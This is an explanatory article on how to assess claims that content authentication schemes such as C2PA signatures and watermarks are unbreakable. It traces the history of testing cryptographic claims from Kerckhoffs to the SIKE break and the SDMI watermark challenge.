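# How to evaluate claims that AI content authentication schemes cannot be broken

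## What a claim of unbreakability can mean

Content authentication is the practice of attaching evidence of origin to a photograph, a recording or a text, so that someone who meets it later can check where it came from. Some tools attach a signed record to the file. Others hide a signal in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. Demand for both has grown as generative AI has made convincing fakes easy to produce, and the people who build these tools have often described them as impossible to defeat. An unbreakability claim is a public statement of that kind: that nobody can forge, remove or fake the marks a scheme produces. Three examples:

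- Adobe (2022), announcing a partnership with the camera makers Leica and Nikon, wrote that each image from a demonstration Leica carried a "forgery-proof signature".
- Critch (2022), in *WordSig*, proposed that speakers in a video display signed QR codes of their words, and put "impossible to deepfake" in the title.
- Erik Svilich, whose company Encypher embeds signatures in text for publishers, promised "binary certainty" in The Innovator's *Cryptography Could Be The Key To Helping Media Thrive*.

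All three rely on digital signatures, whose mathematics is well tested. But a forgery-proof signature on a photograph does not show that the label cannot be removed or that the scene really happened, though a reader may well conclude both.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file by a fixed, public procedure. Anyone who runs the procedure on the same file gets the same number, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry group behind the standard in the Leica camera, compares a file and its record to two puzzle pieces, and its explainer calls it "practically impossible" that any other piece would ever fit.

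A hash alone doesn't show who produced it. Someone who alters a picture can calculate a new hash and replace the old one, as the US standards agency NIST points out in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024). A digital signature solves this problem. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing software hashes the data and combines the result with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient hashes the data again and runs a check with the public key. The check passes only if the signature came from the matching private key and the data have not changed since.

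C2PA's standard applies this in layers. A camera or editing program writes a set of statements about the picture, such as when it was taken and with what device, and hashes each one. It also hashes the picture itself. This hash, called the hard binding, ties the record to the exact bytes of the file. The camera or program then lists all these hashes in a structure called the C2PA claim and signs it. The whole package is the C2PA manifest, which users see as a Content Credential. An altered picture or statement no longer matches its hash, and altering a hash invalidates the signature.

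A public key is only a number, so the recipient still needs to know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a given holder. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking the holder's identity, much as they do for websites. But anyone can also write a certificate for themselves, and signatures made under it will pass the mathematical check. C2PA therefore keeps a list of approved authorities, and its validators (the programs that check manifests) grade files. A file is "well-formed" if the software can read it without errors and "valid" if the signature also matches and nobody has revoked the certificate. It is "trusted" only if the certificate leads back to an authority that the validator recognises. Even then, the signature normally identifies software or a device. Since version 2.0, the core standard has left the identity of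 the human author to optional extensions.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself, not a separate record. In a simplified version for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the language model favours one half whenever it has a choice of words. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 will come from the favoured half, and the count rarely differs from that by more than 14. A text with 140 favoured words is almost certainly marked. If an editor who does not know the key replaces a quarter of the words, the count drops to about 130. Fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary texts would reach that count, so the detector still finds the mark. This ability to survive edits is called robustness.

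A detector always gives a probability, so somebody has to choose the threshold at which it reports a watermark. A lower threshold catches more marked texts but also flags more unmarked ones. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked content that a detector wrongly reports as marked. At a rate of 1 per cent, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays will wrongly accuse about 100 students.

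Signatures have no such grey zone, which is what Svilich meant by binary certainty. He compares a watermark to a fingerprint that might smudge and a signature to a notary's seal, which is fair as far as it goes. But exactness also makes signatures fragile. Saving a photograph again at slightly lower quality changes its bytes and breaks the hard binding, even though the photograph looks the same. Watermark designers accept some uncertainty so that the watermark can survive this kind of handling.

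Under C2PA's standard, a manifest may have a soft binding as well as a hard binding. A soft binding is a watermark, or a fingerprint calculated from how the content looks or sounds, that lets software find a stored copy of the manifest if the original is missing. It is a looser link than a hard binding and may match several files. C2PA lists deliberate mismatches among the threats in its security considerations for the standard.

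### Four properties under one word

"Unbreakable" can refer to any of these:

1. Nobody can forge the mark.
2. Nobody can remove the mark.
3. The mark stays tied to the right content.
4. The information in the mark is true.

Digital signatures protect well against forgery as long as the private key stays private. C2PA's security document describes one attacker who steals a signing key and another who persuades an issuer to hand one over. Both can attach manifests to whatever they like, and those manifests "will pass validation checks" even though neither attacker has broken any cryptography. A claim that nobody can forge the signature may therefore remain technically true after such a theft, even if people are deceived by the signed picture.

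The same document states that the standard "does not offer any protection against the complete removal of C2PA manifests". Deleting a manifest requires no key. Svilich conceded this in the interview in which he offered binary certainty, but argued that a reader who expects a signature from a trusted source and finds none knows that someone has tampered with the text. That inference is sound only if the reader has good reason to expect a signature. It could work for a publisher that signs every article and tells its readers so, but it fails for an arbitrary picture on the internet, because most files never had a signature. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and adds that nobody should judge a file's trustworthiness purely by their presence or absence.

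Binding is harder to define, because a designer has to decide what counts as "the content" and viewers may assume something wider. The hard binding covers the bytes of one file, so a validator will reject a manifest that someone has copied from one photograph to another. Critch's scheme, as its author says, covers only the spoken words and leaves the rest of the video unsigned. In watermarks, binding conflicts with resistance to removal. A mark built to survive rewording will also survive the insertion of the word "not", so the harder a designer makes it to remove, the less it can show that the message is unaltered.

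Cryptographic methods cannot establish whether information is true. NIST likens a signature to the work of a notary, in that the signer attested to the data but may still have been mistaken. A camera can sign a picture that its built-in AI has already altered. A C2PA white paper (2025) makes the same point about Content Credentials, which do not show whether provenance data are "true", only whether they are intact and come from a signer on a known trust list.

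In practice, one of these properties can hold without the others. A press officer with a perfectly secure key can sign a false statement, which is then unforged and correctly bound but still wrong. An unsigned eyewitness photograph may be accurate. A large logo printed across a picture is tedious to remove, but anybody can print the same logo on another picture. A vendor who shows that forging a signature is infeasible has therefore established something useful about the first property on the list, and the buyer should ask for separate evidence on each of the others.

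### How attackers get round a sound signature

Four terms cover most of the attacks in this field.

- Stripping is removing a label or manifest, so that the content looks as if it never had one. It need not be hostile: many internet platforms discard the extra data in uploaded files to protect their users' privacy.
- Spoofing is making content carry a mark that its supposed source never gave it. With signatures this usually means getting hold of a key or misusing a legitimate signing tool; with watermarks it can mean imitating the statistical pattern.
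- Replay is presenting a genuine signature or mark again in a setting for which it was not made. A signed video of a flood, reposted years later as today's news, still verifies.
- The analog hole is the gap that opens when someone shows or plays content and then records it again. C2PA's example is a photograph of a high-definition television: the camera correctly signs what came through its lens, and the viewer takes the scene for a real event.

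Only spoofing produces a mark that its supposed source did not make. In the television case, every component works as designed and validation succeeds. C2PA lists that case under "misrepresentation and assumptions", among attacks on human judgement rather than on the technology. This classification is reasonable for an engineer deciding what to fix, but it makes no difference to someone deciding whether to believe a photograph.

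### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

Nobody can alter a tamper-proof object, while a tamper-evident object shows when somebody has altered it, like a jam jar whose lid pops on first opening. Signed files are tamper-evident. Anyone can edit a signed photograph, and the signature's only protection is that the next check will fail.

C2PA uses "tamper-evident" throughout its documents. Marketing has been looser, and Leica's *Partnership for greater trust in digital photography*, on its company website, uses "forgery-proof". Even "tamper-evident" has limits. If an attacker cuts one statement out of a manifest, the hashes no longer match and the validator reports the mismatch. But if the attacker deletes the whole manifest, the validator has nothing to check, and the file is indistinguishable from the great majority of files, which never had one.

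Evidence of tampering also helps only if someone checks it. Critch warns that viewers have no protection if they trust a video because a code appears on screen but do not scan it, or if they scan it with a fake app. The same applies to any badge that people learn to recognise but do not click.

### What 128 bits of strength buys

Cryptographers measure in bits how hard an algorithm is to break. According to NIST's glossary, a *security strength* of S bits means an attacker should expect to need roughly 2^S basic operations. A common level for signatures is 128 bits.

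The number 2^128 is about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose an attacker can make 10^18 trials a second, roughly the rate at which the largest supercomputers do simple arithmetic. This is generous to the attacker, since one trial takes far more than one step of arithmetic. At that rate, 2^128 trials would take 3.4 × 10^20 seconds, or about 10^13 years, which is nearly 800 times the present age of the universe.

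Someone can upload the photograph to a site that discards its manifest, repost an old signed recording under a new caption, or photograph a screen with a signing camera, all without attempting any of the 2^128 trials a forger would need. Raising the strength to 256 bits would multiply the forger's work by another 3.4 × 10^38 but would not slow any of these three actions. It is therefore a mistake to cite the large number in defence of a whole authentication system, even when the number is right.

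The number is an estimate based on the best published attack, and it falls when somebody finds a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

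It is not public whether the signatures on photographs and texts are affected. The joint statement names no algorithm, as The Rupture Brief noted in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), and leaves open whether the weaknesses affect the elliptic-curve mathematics that WordSig's signatures rely on. According to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the US National Security Agency has urged a faster move to the post-quantum standards, but officials did not say that anyone had broken current encryption. Otto also reports that separate research by Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of those standards, one of them a signature scheme. Anthropic found no practical break but became "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run.

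Every claim about forgery thus depends on a threat model, which lists what an attacker is assumed to know, have and want, and what the designers chose not to consider. In its threat model, C2PA assumes that attackers do not start with the private keys, and it excludes attacks by quantum computers. These assumptions are ordinary for such a standard, and C2PA states them openly. They matter more for a photograph than for a web connection that lasts a few seconds, because people may consult the photograph decades later. C2PA can replace an ageing algorithm in its list of supported algorithms, but a file signed with the old one keeps its old signature until somebody signs it again.

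## How cryptographers came to test such claims, 1883 to 2022

C2PA publishes its standard, so attackers can read it, and relies on signers to keep their private keys secret. Cryptographers have separated a public method from a secret key since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published an essay on army ciphers. He wrote it partly because he was exasperated by people who claimed their ciphers were unreadable.

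### Kerckhoffs and the captured codebook

In *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs was astonished that professors recommended systems for wartime use that a codebreaker with a little experience would solve in under an hour. He attributed this partly to the lack of serious work on codebreaking. Voltaire had once called people who boasted of reading coded letters charlatans, and General Lewal, a former commander of the French staff college, had declared that ciphers which switch alphabets as they go could not be read, or only with enormous difficulty.

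Kerckhoffs describes how the French war ministry received an enciphered dispatch from a military attaché one Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer, his own son, to try to decipher the dispatch without the key. The officer had the text a few hours later.

Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. Everybody agreed that it should work over the telegraph, that one person should be able to carry and operate it, and that it should be easy to use. The other three requirements were controversial.

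- Nobody should be able to break the system in practice, even if a mathematician could do so in theory.
- The system should not need secrecy, so that no harm follows if the enemy captures it.
- The correspondents should be able to remember the key without written notes, and to change it whenever they like.

He used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of tables, code dictionaries and machines, as opposed to the key. The French army was using a code dictionary that many officers had to carry, and any of them might lose a copy in battle. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy without making it less secure. This idea is now called Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Designers can still keep the details private, but they should assume the attacker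 knows them. Makers of watermarks still disagree about how far the principle applies to them, especially about whether to keep detectors secret.

Defenders of weaker ciphers replied that a battlefield order matters for only three or four hours, and that an army can always change the key. Kerckhoffs answered that an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every later one in the same key, and that nobody should count on timely key changes during a long campaign. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English edition, think modern readers quote the rule about secrecy and forget the one about replacing keys. The two rules belong together because a device with a public design and a key its owner cannot replace is permanently insecure once that key is stolen.

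### Shannon's proof and its price

Kerckhoffs thought that a mathematically unbreakable cipher was impossible under his conditions. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon showed exactly what such a cipher would require. He adopted the assumption that the enemy knows the system, which he called "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". He defined a cipher as perfectly secret if intercepting a message does not change the enemy's estimate of what it says. His smallest example is a cipher for a one-word answer.

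| Answer | Sent under key A | Sent under key B |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0 | 1 |
| no | 1 | 0 |

An enemy who intercepts a 0 could be seeing either a "yes" encrypted under key A or a "no" encrypted under key B. If the sender picked the key by tossing a fair coin, the enemy learns nothing from the 0, even with unlimited computing power.

Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages. An interceptor must not be able to rule out any message, so for any intercepted text, each possible message needs a key that would encrypt it to that text. These keys must all be different, because if one key encrypted two messages to the same text, the recipient could not tell which was meant. In practice, this means a random key as long as the message, as in the one-time pad. To send a five-megabyte photograph, the two parties must already have shared five megabytes of key by some safe route.

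They must also never reuse the key. If they use one key from the table above for two answers, matching digits show that the answers were the same, and the guarantee no longer holds. Shannon thought such systems could be used for messages between the highest levels of command, or where only a few messages are possible.

The one-time pad is the best-founded unbreakability claim in cryptography, but even under ideal conditions the proof covers only secrecy. On its own, the pad gives no protection against forged messages. Somebody who controls the line can change a 0 into a 1, which turns "yes" into "no" under either key, and the recipient will decipher the result without noticing.

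Shannon also explained why a very large number of keys is weak evidence that a cipher is secure. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, and a machine that tried a million of them a second would need trillions of years. People can still solve such ciphers by hand because they can work out the key piece by piece. The most common symbol in an English text probably stands for E, and the solver can check a guess about one letter without knowing the rest. Shannon thought the crucial weakness of most ciphers was that their keys could be worked out in this way.

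He added that many systems had been built to resist every known method of attack and were then broken by a new one. For more assurance, he suggested designing a cipher so that breaking it would require solving a problem already known to be laborious. This approach became the main method of modern cryptographic proof.

### What counts as forging a signature

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed digital signatures in 1976, and a dozen or so schemes followed within a decade. Their inventors tended to call them secure without saying against what. In *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (1988), Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest reviewed eleven earlier proposals. For four of them, someone had already found a way to sign almost any message without the owner's secret key. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest thought such breaks were to be expected while nobody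 had defined "secure", and they supplied a definition.

It has two parts: what the attacker may do, and what counts as success. At the weak end, the attacker has only the public key. At the strong end, the attacker can get the real signer to sign any message, look at the result, and choose the next message accordingly. This may sound absurdly generous, but Goldwasser and colleagues point to the notary, who signs more or less whatever people bring in. Success ranges from working out the secret key down to producing one valid signature on one new message, even a meaningless one. The definition pairs the strongest attacker with the lowest bar for success, so a scheme that meets it is safe against all the combinations in between. Cryptographers now usually describe it as a game:

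1. The signer creates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker asks for signatures on any messages, one after another.
3. The attacker hands in a message with a signature.
4. The attacker wins if the signature passes the check and the signer never signed that message.

A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible chance of winning. "Realistic" and "negligible" have technical meanings that depend on the length of the key. As keys get longer, the attacker's computing time may grow only moderately, and the chance of winning must shrink too fast for that extra time to make up for it.

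The condition in step 4 is important for content authentication because an attacker who shows a genuine signature to somebody new has not won. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to passing around an authentic handwritten signature. The definition therefore excludes replay, and it also excludes key theft and false statements by the rightful signer. When cryptographers call a signature unforgeable, they are referring only to this game.

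### What a proof by reduction gives

Cryptographers use a reduction to show that no attacker can forge signatures. They prove that anyone who could forge them could also solve some famous hard problem, and then argue that nobody can forge signatures because nobody can solve that problem.

For example, in a signature scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979, the signer publishes a number n that is the product of two large secret primes. The message is treated as a number, and its signature is a square root of that number "modulo n", meaning a number whose square leaves the message as the remainder after division by n. If n is 77, which is 7 × 11, then 2 and 9 are both square roots of 4, because 2 squared is 4 and 9 squared is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4. Adding the two roots gives 11 and subtracting them gives 7, which are the secret primes.

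Anyone with a machine that forges Rabin signatures, meaning one that finds square roots modulo n, could use it to factor n. They would choose a random number, square it modulo n, and give the machine the result. About half the time, the machine would return a root that is neither the original number nor its negative modulo n, and the two roots together would reveal the factors of n. So if factoring n is out of reach, forging signatures is too.

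But the signer also computes square roots, so an attacker who can choose what the signer signs can learn the factors in the same way, as Rabin noticed. He suggested adding random padding to each message before signing. This blocks the attack but also breaks the proof, because a forger of padded messages no longer supplies the square roots that factoring needs. For some years experts believed that no scheme could have both such a proof and resistance to this attack, because any proof that showed how to factor with a forger's help would also show how to factor with the signer's. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that Rivest had misled another author on this point. Their scheme achieves both goals. The signer first vouches for a fresh random value and then uses that value to vouch for the message, so an attacker who chooses the messages still does not control the numbers to which the signer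 applies the secret key.

A reduction is very useful because it replaces an open-ended question, whether anyone has thought of every attack, with a narrow one that many people have studied for a long time. It still leaves three things to check.

A security proof based on a hard problem guarantees security only if the problem is actually hard. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a large quantum computer would make it easy. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in this kind of underlying mathematics, where a discovery can undermine a scheme even if its proof is correct.

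A security proof has to give a meaningful bound at the key sizes people use. Suppose factoring a given n takes 2^128 steps, and the reduction has to run the forger about a million times (2^20) to find the factors. Then the proof rules out only forgers that need fewer than 2^108 steps, which is still a large number but smaller than the advertised 2^128.

Finally, a proof covers only the kinds of attack its definition allows. Goldwasser and colleagues limit their claim to an enemy who uses the scheme "in a natural manner". That excludes somebody who measures how long the signing chip takes or how much power it draws. The watermark proofs that researchers began to publish in 2023 have the same structure, and readers can check them in the same three places.

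### Schneier's warning signs

By the late 1990s companies were selling encryption to the public, and most buyers could not have followed a reduction. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer whose consulting firm reviewed dozens of products a year, began to collect the advertisements in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. Schneier (1998) observed there that anyone, amateur or expert, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". A designer's failure to break his own algorithm is therefore no evidence that it is secure, and the evidence has to come from years of attempts by skilled people. Schneier tells of an amateur who kept bringing new versions of a cipher to a friend of Schneier's, who broke each one. The friend finally gave him a choice of three sealed envelopes, each containing an attack on the latest version, and told him to take one and not to return until he had found the other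 two attacks, and the amateur never came back.

For buyers, Schneier (1999), in *Crypto-Gram*, listed nine signs of "snake oil", the old American term for quack medicine:

1. Pseudo-mathematical gobbledygook, such as a "unique in-house developed incremental base shift algorithm".
2. New mathematics. He names chaos theory and neural networks among the fields that outsiders like to turn into ciphers.
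3. Proprietary cryptography, where the company will not say how the product works.
4. Extreme cluelessness. One firm boasted that its encryption was simple enough for a portable PC, which is true of all encryption.
5. Ridiculous key lengths. One firm offered a million bits, when a search through 256-bit keys is already beyond imagining.
6. One-time pads, because most products that advertise one do not contain one, and a real one is unusable for the mass market.
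7. Unsubstantiated claims, including "military-grade", for which no standard exists.
8. Security proofs. Some are fake, and others are real but have little to do with the security of the product.
9. Cracking contests, in which a company offers a prize to anyone who breaks its system and treats an unclaimed prize as proof.

A longer list of the same period, Interhack's *Snake Oil Warning Signs*, has "Unbreakability" as one of its headings. Schneier mentions a program called UBE98, short for "unbreakable encryption", that somebody broke in a day.

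He says that bad products can avoid all nine signs and a good one might show several. RSA, now one of the most trusted signature methods, showed one of them in 1977 because it was new mathematics. The signs are evidence about the vendor, because people who misunderstand keys in their advertising have probably misunderstood them in their code too. They are much less useful for judging a competent vendor with a sound algorithm. A company that signs photographs with a standard method from a public software library would pass nearly the whole list, but its label could still be lost the first time someone uploads the photograph.

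Schneier knew that a system's security depends on more than its encryption algorithm. In *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1999) compared two systems for securing internet connections. A committee had developed IPSec in the open since 1992, and outsiders had proposed, broken and repaired its parts. Microsoft developed its rival, PPTP, internally. PPTP used a known encryption algorithm, but in a way that made it insecure, and the parts Microsoft invented itself were all badly flawed. Nobody outside Microsoft noticed the flaws until Schneier's firm published them in the summer of 1998, after Microsoft had shipped PPTP in Windows 95 and Windows NT.

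### Fifteen candidates for one cipher

The most successful use of public review was the contest to replace DES, the US government's standard cipher. DES dated from 1977 and had 56-bit keys. By early 1999, according to Schneier, a group of amateurs could find a DES key in 21 hours. NIST had asked for a replacement in 1997, to be called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and invited anyone in the world to submit a design. Submitters had to publish their designs in full and let everyone use the winner free of charge.

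Fifteen designs reached the first round in August 1998. NIST did some testing itself, but much of the work came from the competitors, who had an incentive to break one another's designs. Schneier had helped design a candidate called Twofish, and his team had spent over 1,000 hours trying to break it. In October he reported that his colleagues had already found attacks on two rival designs. NIST cut the field to five in August 1999: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and it published the finished standard in November 2001.

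When a company runs the kind of contest on Schneier's list, offering a prize for a decrypted message, most experts don't bother to try, so an unclaimed prize gives the buyer no evidence of security. The AES contest was more informative because analysts published partial results. Rijndael with a 128-bit key scrambles the data in ten rounds, and analysts had found attacks on versions cut down to six or seven. That gave NIST a rough measure of the safety margin. In 2011 researchers found a way to recover a 128-bit AES key with about a quarter of the work of trying every key, which is still infeasible. By 2022 nobody had published an attack that was close to practical.

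### An hour on one processor core

In 2016 NIST began a second worldwide contest, this time for public-key methods that would resist quantum computers. One entry, SIKE, let two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. Its security rested on a problem about maps between elliptic curves. Many ordinary signatures also use elliptic curves, but they rely on a different problem. David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed the underlying method in 2011, and researchers had studied it since. Castryck and Decru (2023), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, list the earlier attacks. The generic ones were far too slow to be practical, and the others worked only on unusual variants or against a key that its owner kept reusing. On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round.

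Before the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium posted a way to recover the secret key. Doge Protocol (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, reported it on NIST's discussion forum on 30 July. The attack broke the smallest proposed version of SIKE in about 62 minutes on a single processor core, and a later version of the attack took about ten. On 1 August, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT summarised the damage in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022), the source of the figures in the table. NIST's levels run from 1 (about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key) to 5 (about as hard as AES with a 256-bit key).

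| Version of SIKE | NIST level it aimed at | Time to break on one core |
|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 | under 1 hour |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | about 2 hours |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | about 8 hours |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | about 20 hours |

The designers had estimated that an attack would take roughly 2^128 steps or more. A processor core does perhaps three billion steps a second, so 62 minutes allows about 10^13 steps, or 2^43. Larger keys barely helped. Going from the lowest security level to the highest should have multiplied the attacker's work by an enormous factor, but it increased the work only about twentyfold.

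The attack uses extra information that SIKE had to make public for the method to work, together with a theorem from pure mathematics that was already 25 years old. The theorem predated the system by more than a decade, but the people who knew one had not connected it with the other. Specialists uneasy about the extra information had worried that "there might still be major attacks to be discovered, and they were right", said Steven Galbraith of the University of Auckland in an article that StatNano (2022) republished. SIKE also had a reduction, which showed that an attacker would have to solve the curve problem. That remained true, but the problem turned out to be easy.

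### A valid proof and an open network

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, also of KU Leuven, found a different sort of gap in WPA2, the security system of nearly every protected Wi-Fi network. When a phone joins such a network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. This handshake had been used for about fourteen years without a known attack, and in 2005 researchers at Stanford University had published a proof that the key stays secret and that each side really is talking to the other.

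Both statements are true, and Vanhoef and Piessens did not contradict either. They showed that an attacker within radio range, placed between the phone and the access point, could make the phone reinstall a key it was already using. Wi-Fi encryption combines the key with a counter so that no two packets are scrambled in the same way, and reinstalling the key reset the counter to its starting value. The phone then scrambled new packets in the same way as earlier ones, which Shannon's conditions for the one-time pad rule out. The attacker never learned the key but could decrypt some of the traffic and, in some configurations, insert forged data. Vanhoef and Piessens called the attack KRACK, for key reinstallation attack.

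The model behind the 2005 proof covered how the two sides agree on a key, but not the moment a device starts to use it, so the proof did not address a device installing the same key twice. The flaw was in the Wi-Fi standard, so devices that followed it correctly were vulnerable. Apple's iOS and Microsoft's Windows escaped the main form of the attack because they refused a repeated handshake message, which violated the standard. The attack did not require breaking AES, which most of the affected networks used to encrypt their traffic.

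Manufacturers could repair KRACK with a software update, and later analysts extended the model to cover key installation and proved that the repaired handshake resists the attack. An update could not repair SIKE, because the failure was in its mathematics. Someone assessing a proof therefore has two jobs. The first is to ask specialists how long they have studied the hard problem and how uneasy they are about it. The second is to compare the model with the actual product, step by step, and look for anything the model leaves out. The comparison needs less mathematics and is more useful for content authentication, where the signatures are mostly standard but the cameras, apps and websites around them are not.

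### What the wait costs

Public review is slow. Schneier thought in 1999 that a new algorithm might need five to ten years to earn trust. AES took almost five years from NIST's first announcement to the finished standard, while banks and government offices were still running DES, which amateurs were breaking in under a day. Work on IPSec began in 1992, and the committee published its main batch of standards in November 1998. In 1996, a company that wanted to connect its offices securely could buy PPTP from Microsoft or wait for IPSec, the better system. Waiting meant two more years with no protection or something improvised, and it isn't obvious that every company should have done that.

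Years of public study do not guarantee security either. The method behind SIKE had been studied publicly for eleven years, longer than Schneier's upper figure, before researchers broke it over a weekend. The US Naval Research Laboratory found a minor flaw in an implementation of IPSec even after extensive scrutiny. Critics of open review can fairly say that it finds only the weaknesses people look for and cannot show that none remain.

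Public review changes who finds a weakness and when. Castryck and Decru published their attack while SIKE was still a candidate, and NIST dropped it before anyone had to rely on it as a standard. PPTP's flaws came to light only after Microsoft had sold it as a secure product, and in Schneier's judgement Microsoft's later repairs did not fix them properly.

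## Copyright watermarks and the first signed cameras, 1996 to 2011

Like PPTP, the first commercial watermarks and the first cameras that certified their own pictures were on sale before outsiders found their flaws. This was well before people worried about AI-generated images.

### Why the record companies wanted inaudible marks

Cassette recordings sound worse each time they are copied, but digital copies don't degrade. Film and music companies feared for their livelihoods if anyone could make unlimited perfect copies, according to *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems* (Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn, 1998). In the 1980s, Sony and Philips had tried a simple remedy for digital audio tape. A marker in each recording's header distinguished originals from copies, so a customer could tape a CD for the car but could not copy somebody else's tape. The scheme failed because some manufacturers built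 recorders that ignored the marker.

An inaudible watermark promised more, because it would be part of the music and would go wherever the music went. Record companies hoped to use it to track broadcasts, control copying and gather evidence against pirates. In June 1997 their international federation, the IFPI, published a request for proposals with four main requirements:

- The mark must not affect the sound quality.
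- It must survive a list of ordinary processes, including MPEG compression, added noise, stretching by 10 per cent, and two rounds of conversion to an analogue signal and back.
- There must be no other way to remove or alter it without making the recording unusable.
- It must carry 20 bits of data per second.

The two analogue conversions imitate someone playing a recording and taping it again, and were an attempt to close the analogue hole. Engineers can test for this, and for everything else in the second requirement, by working through the list. The third requirement is that the scheme be unbreakable. "No other way" covers every method anyone might think of later, so no supplier could demonstrate that its scheme complies.

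### StirMark

Several companies were already selling software that hid copyright marks in pictures. Fabien Petitcolas, Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn of the University of Cambridge decided to attack as many of these products as they could find. They reasoned that cryptography had matured through repeated rounds of proposal and attack, and that watermarking would have to mature the same way.

Kuhn's group found that many marks survived any single everyday change to a picture, such as rotation, resizing or compression, but failed when several mild changes were combined. A maker who tested each change separately would have missed the weakness. Kuhn then wrote StirMark, a free program that imitates the effect of printing a picture on a good printer and scanning it back in, which a viewer would hardly notice. Kuhn (1997), in *StirMark*, reported with some surprise that the program could make the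 marks of every tool his group had located unrecognisable "more or less reliably", especially if JPEG compression followed.

In one test the researchers marked a photograph of King's College Chapel with a method developed at the electronics company NEC. The mark recovered from the undistorted picture scored 21.08 for similarity to the original mark. After StirMark distorted the picture, the score fell to 3.74, well below the level at which the detector reports a mark.

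A person using StirMark did not need the secret key, a copy of the detector or any knowledge of how the mark worked. Kerckhoffs had asked designers to assume that the enemy knows everything except the key, but these marks failed even against attackers without that knowledge. One method of marking sound, which hides data in echoes too short to hear, withstood the researchers' general attack on audio. They had to design a separate attack for it, which also worked.

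PictureMarc, the most widely used picture mark, came bundled with Adobe Photoshop and Corel Draw. Each customer had a public identity number and a two-digit password. In 1997 an anonymous author published a way around the password check, which let anyone mark a picture in another customer's name or replace an existing mark. This was a spoofing attack rather than a removal attack like StirMark, and a stronger signal would not have prevented it.

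Even an intact watermark did not always prove who owned a picture. Scott Craver and colleagues had shown that with many schemes, a pirate could claim that a marked picture was his own work with a rival's mark added, because nothing in the picture showed which mark came first. Petitcolas and colleagues thought the remedy was a separate service that records when each owner registered a work.

"Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems" (1998) concluded that any system that tried to meet the IFPI's whole list of requirements would fail. It estimated that many music recordings contain only a few bits of information per second, so adding 20 more that would survive any distortion an opponent chose was very ambitious. It considered a practical scheme probably feasible for counting how often radio stations play a song, because that mark has to survive only ordinary interference, though the same mark could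 be useless against pirates.

The Cambridge group proposed that any image watermark that fails StirMark at its default settings should be considered "unacceptably easy to break". By their account, this ruled out most commercial products. In *Evaluation of copyright marking systems*, Petitcolas and Anderson (1999) proposed a fuller benchmark because nobody could compare the many systems on offer. A shared benchmark stops makers from choosing their own tests, as they had until then, but it sets only a minimum standard. A designer can adjust a watermark until it passes a published test, and Petitcolas and colleagues left open whether any scheme could withstand every new distortion an attacker might invent.

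### The SDMI challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music and computer companies, nevertheless planned to put watermarks in songs and detectors in music players. A player would refuse to play a marked song if the watermark showed that somebody had compressed it, as people did before sharing music online. In September 2000 SDMI invited the public to break six candidate technologies, four of them watermarks, for prizes of up to $60,000.

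*Reading Between the Lines*, a paper by Craver, McGregor and colleagues at Princeton, Rice University and the research centre PARC, gives the fullest account of the rules. The contest ran from 15 September to 8 October. For each watermark, entrants received three two-minute recordings: a song without the mark, the same song with it, and a different song with the mark. They had to produce a version of the third recording that sounded the same but had no detectable mark. SDMI did not describe the technologies or supply the marking or detecting software. Entrants could only upload a file to an automated checker on SDMI's website, known as the oracle, and wait for an email with the result.

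Anyone who downloaded the music had to accept an agreement that allowed its use only during the contest. Winners who wanted the prize money also had to sign away the right to discuss what they had found. The team gave up the money so that it could publish.

Craver and colleagues reported that they had defeated all four watermarks, and the oracle's emails confirmed each success. They also worked out enough about one scheme to search published patents for it, and found one that appeared to describe it. The documentation SDMI had withheld was therefore probably already public.

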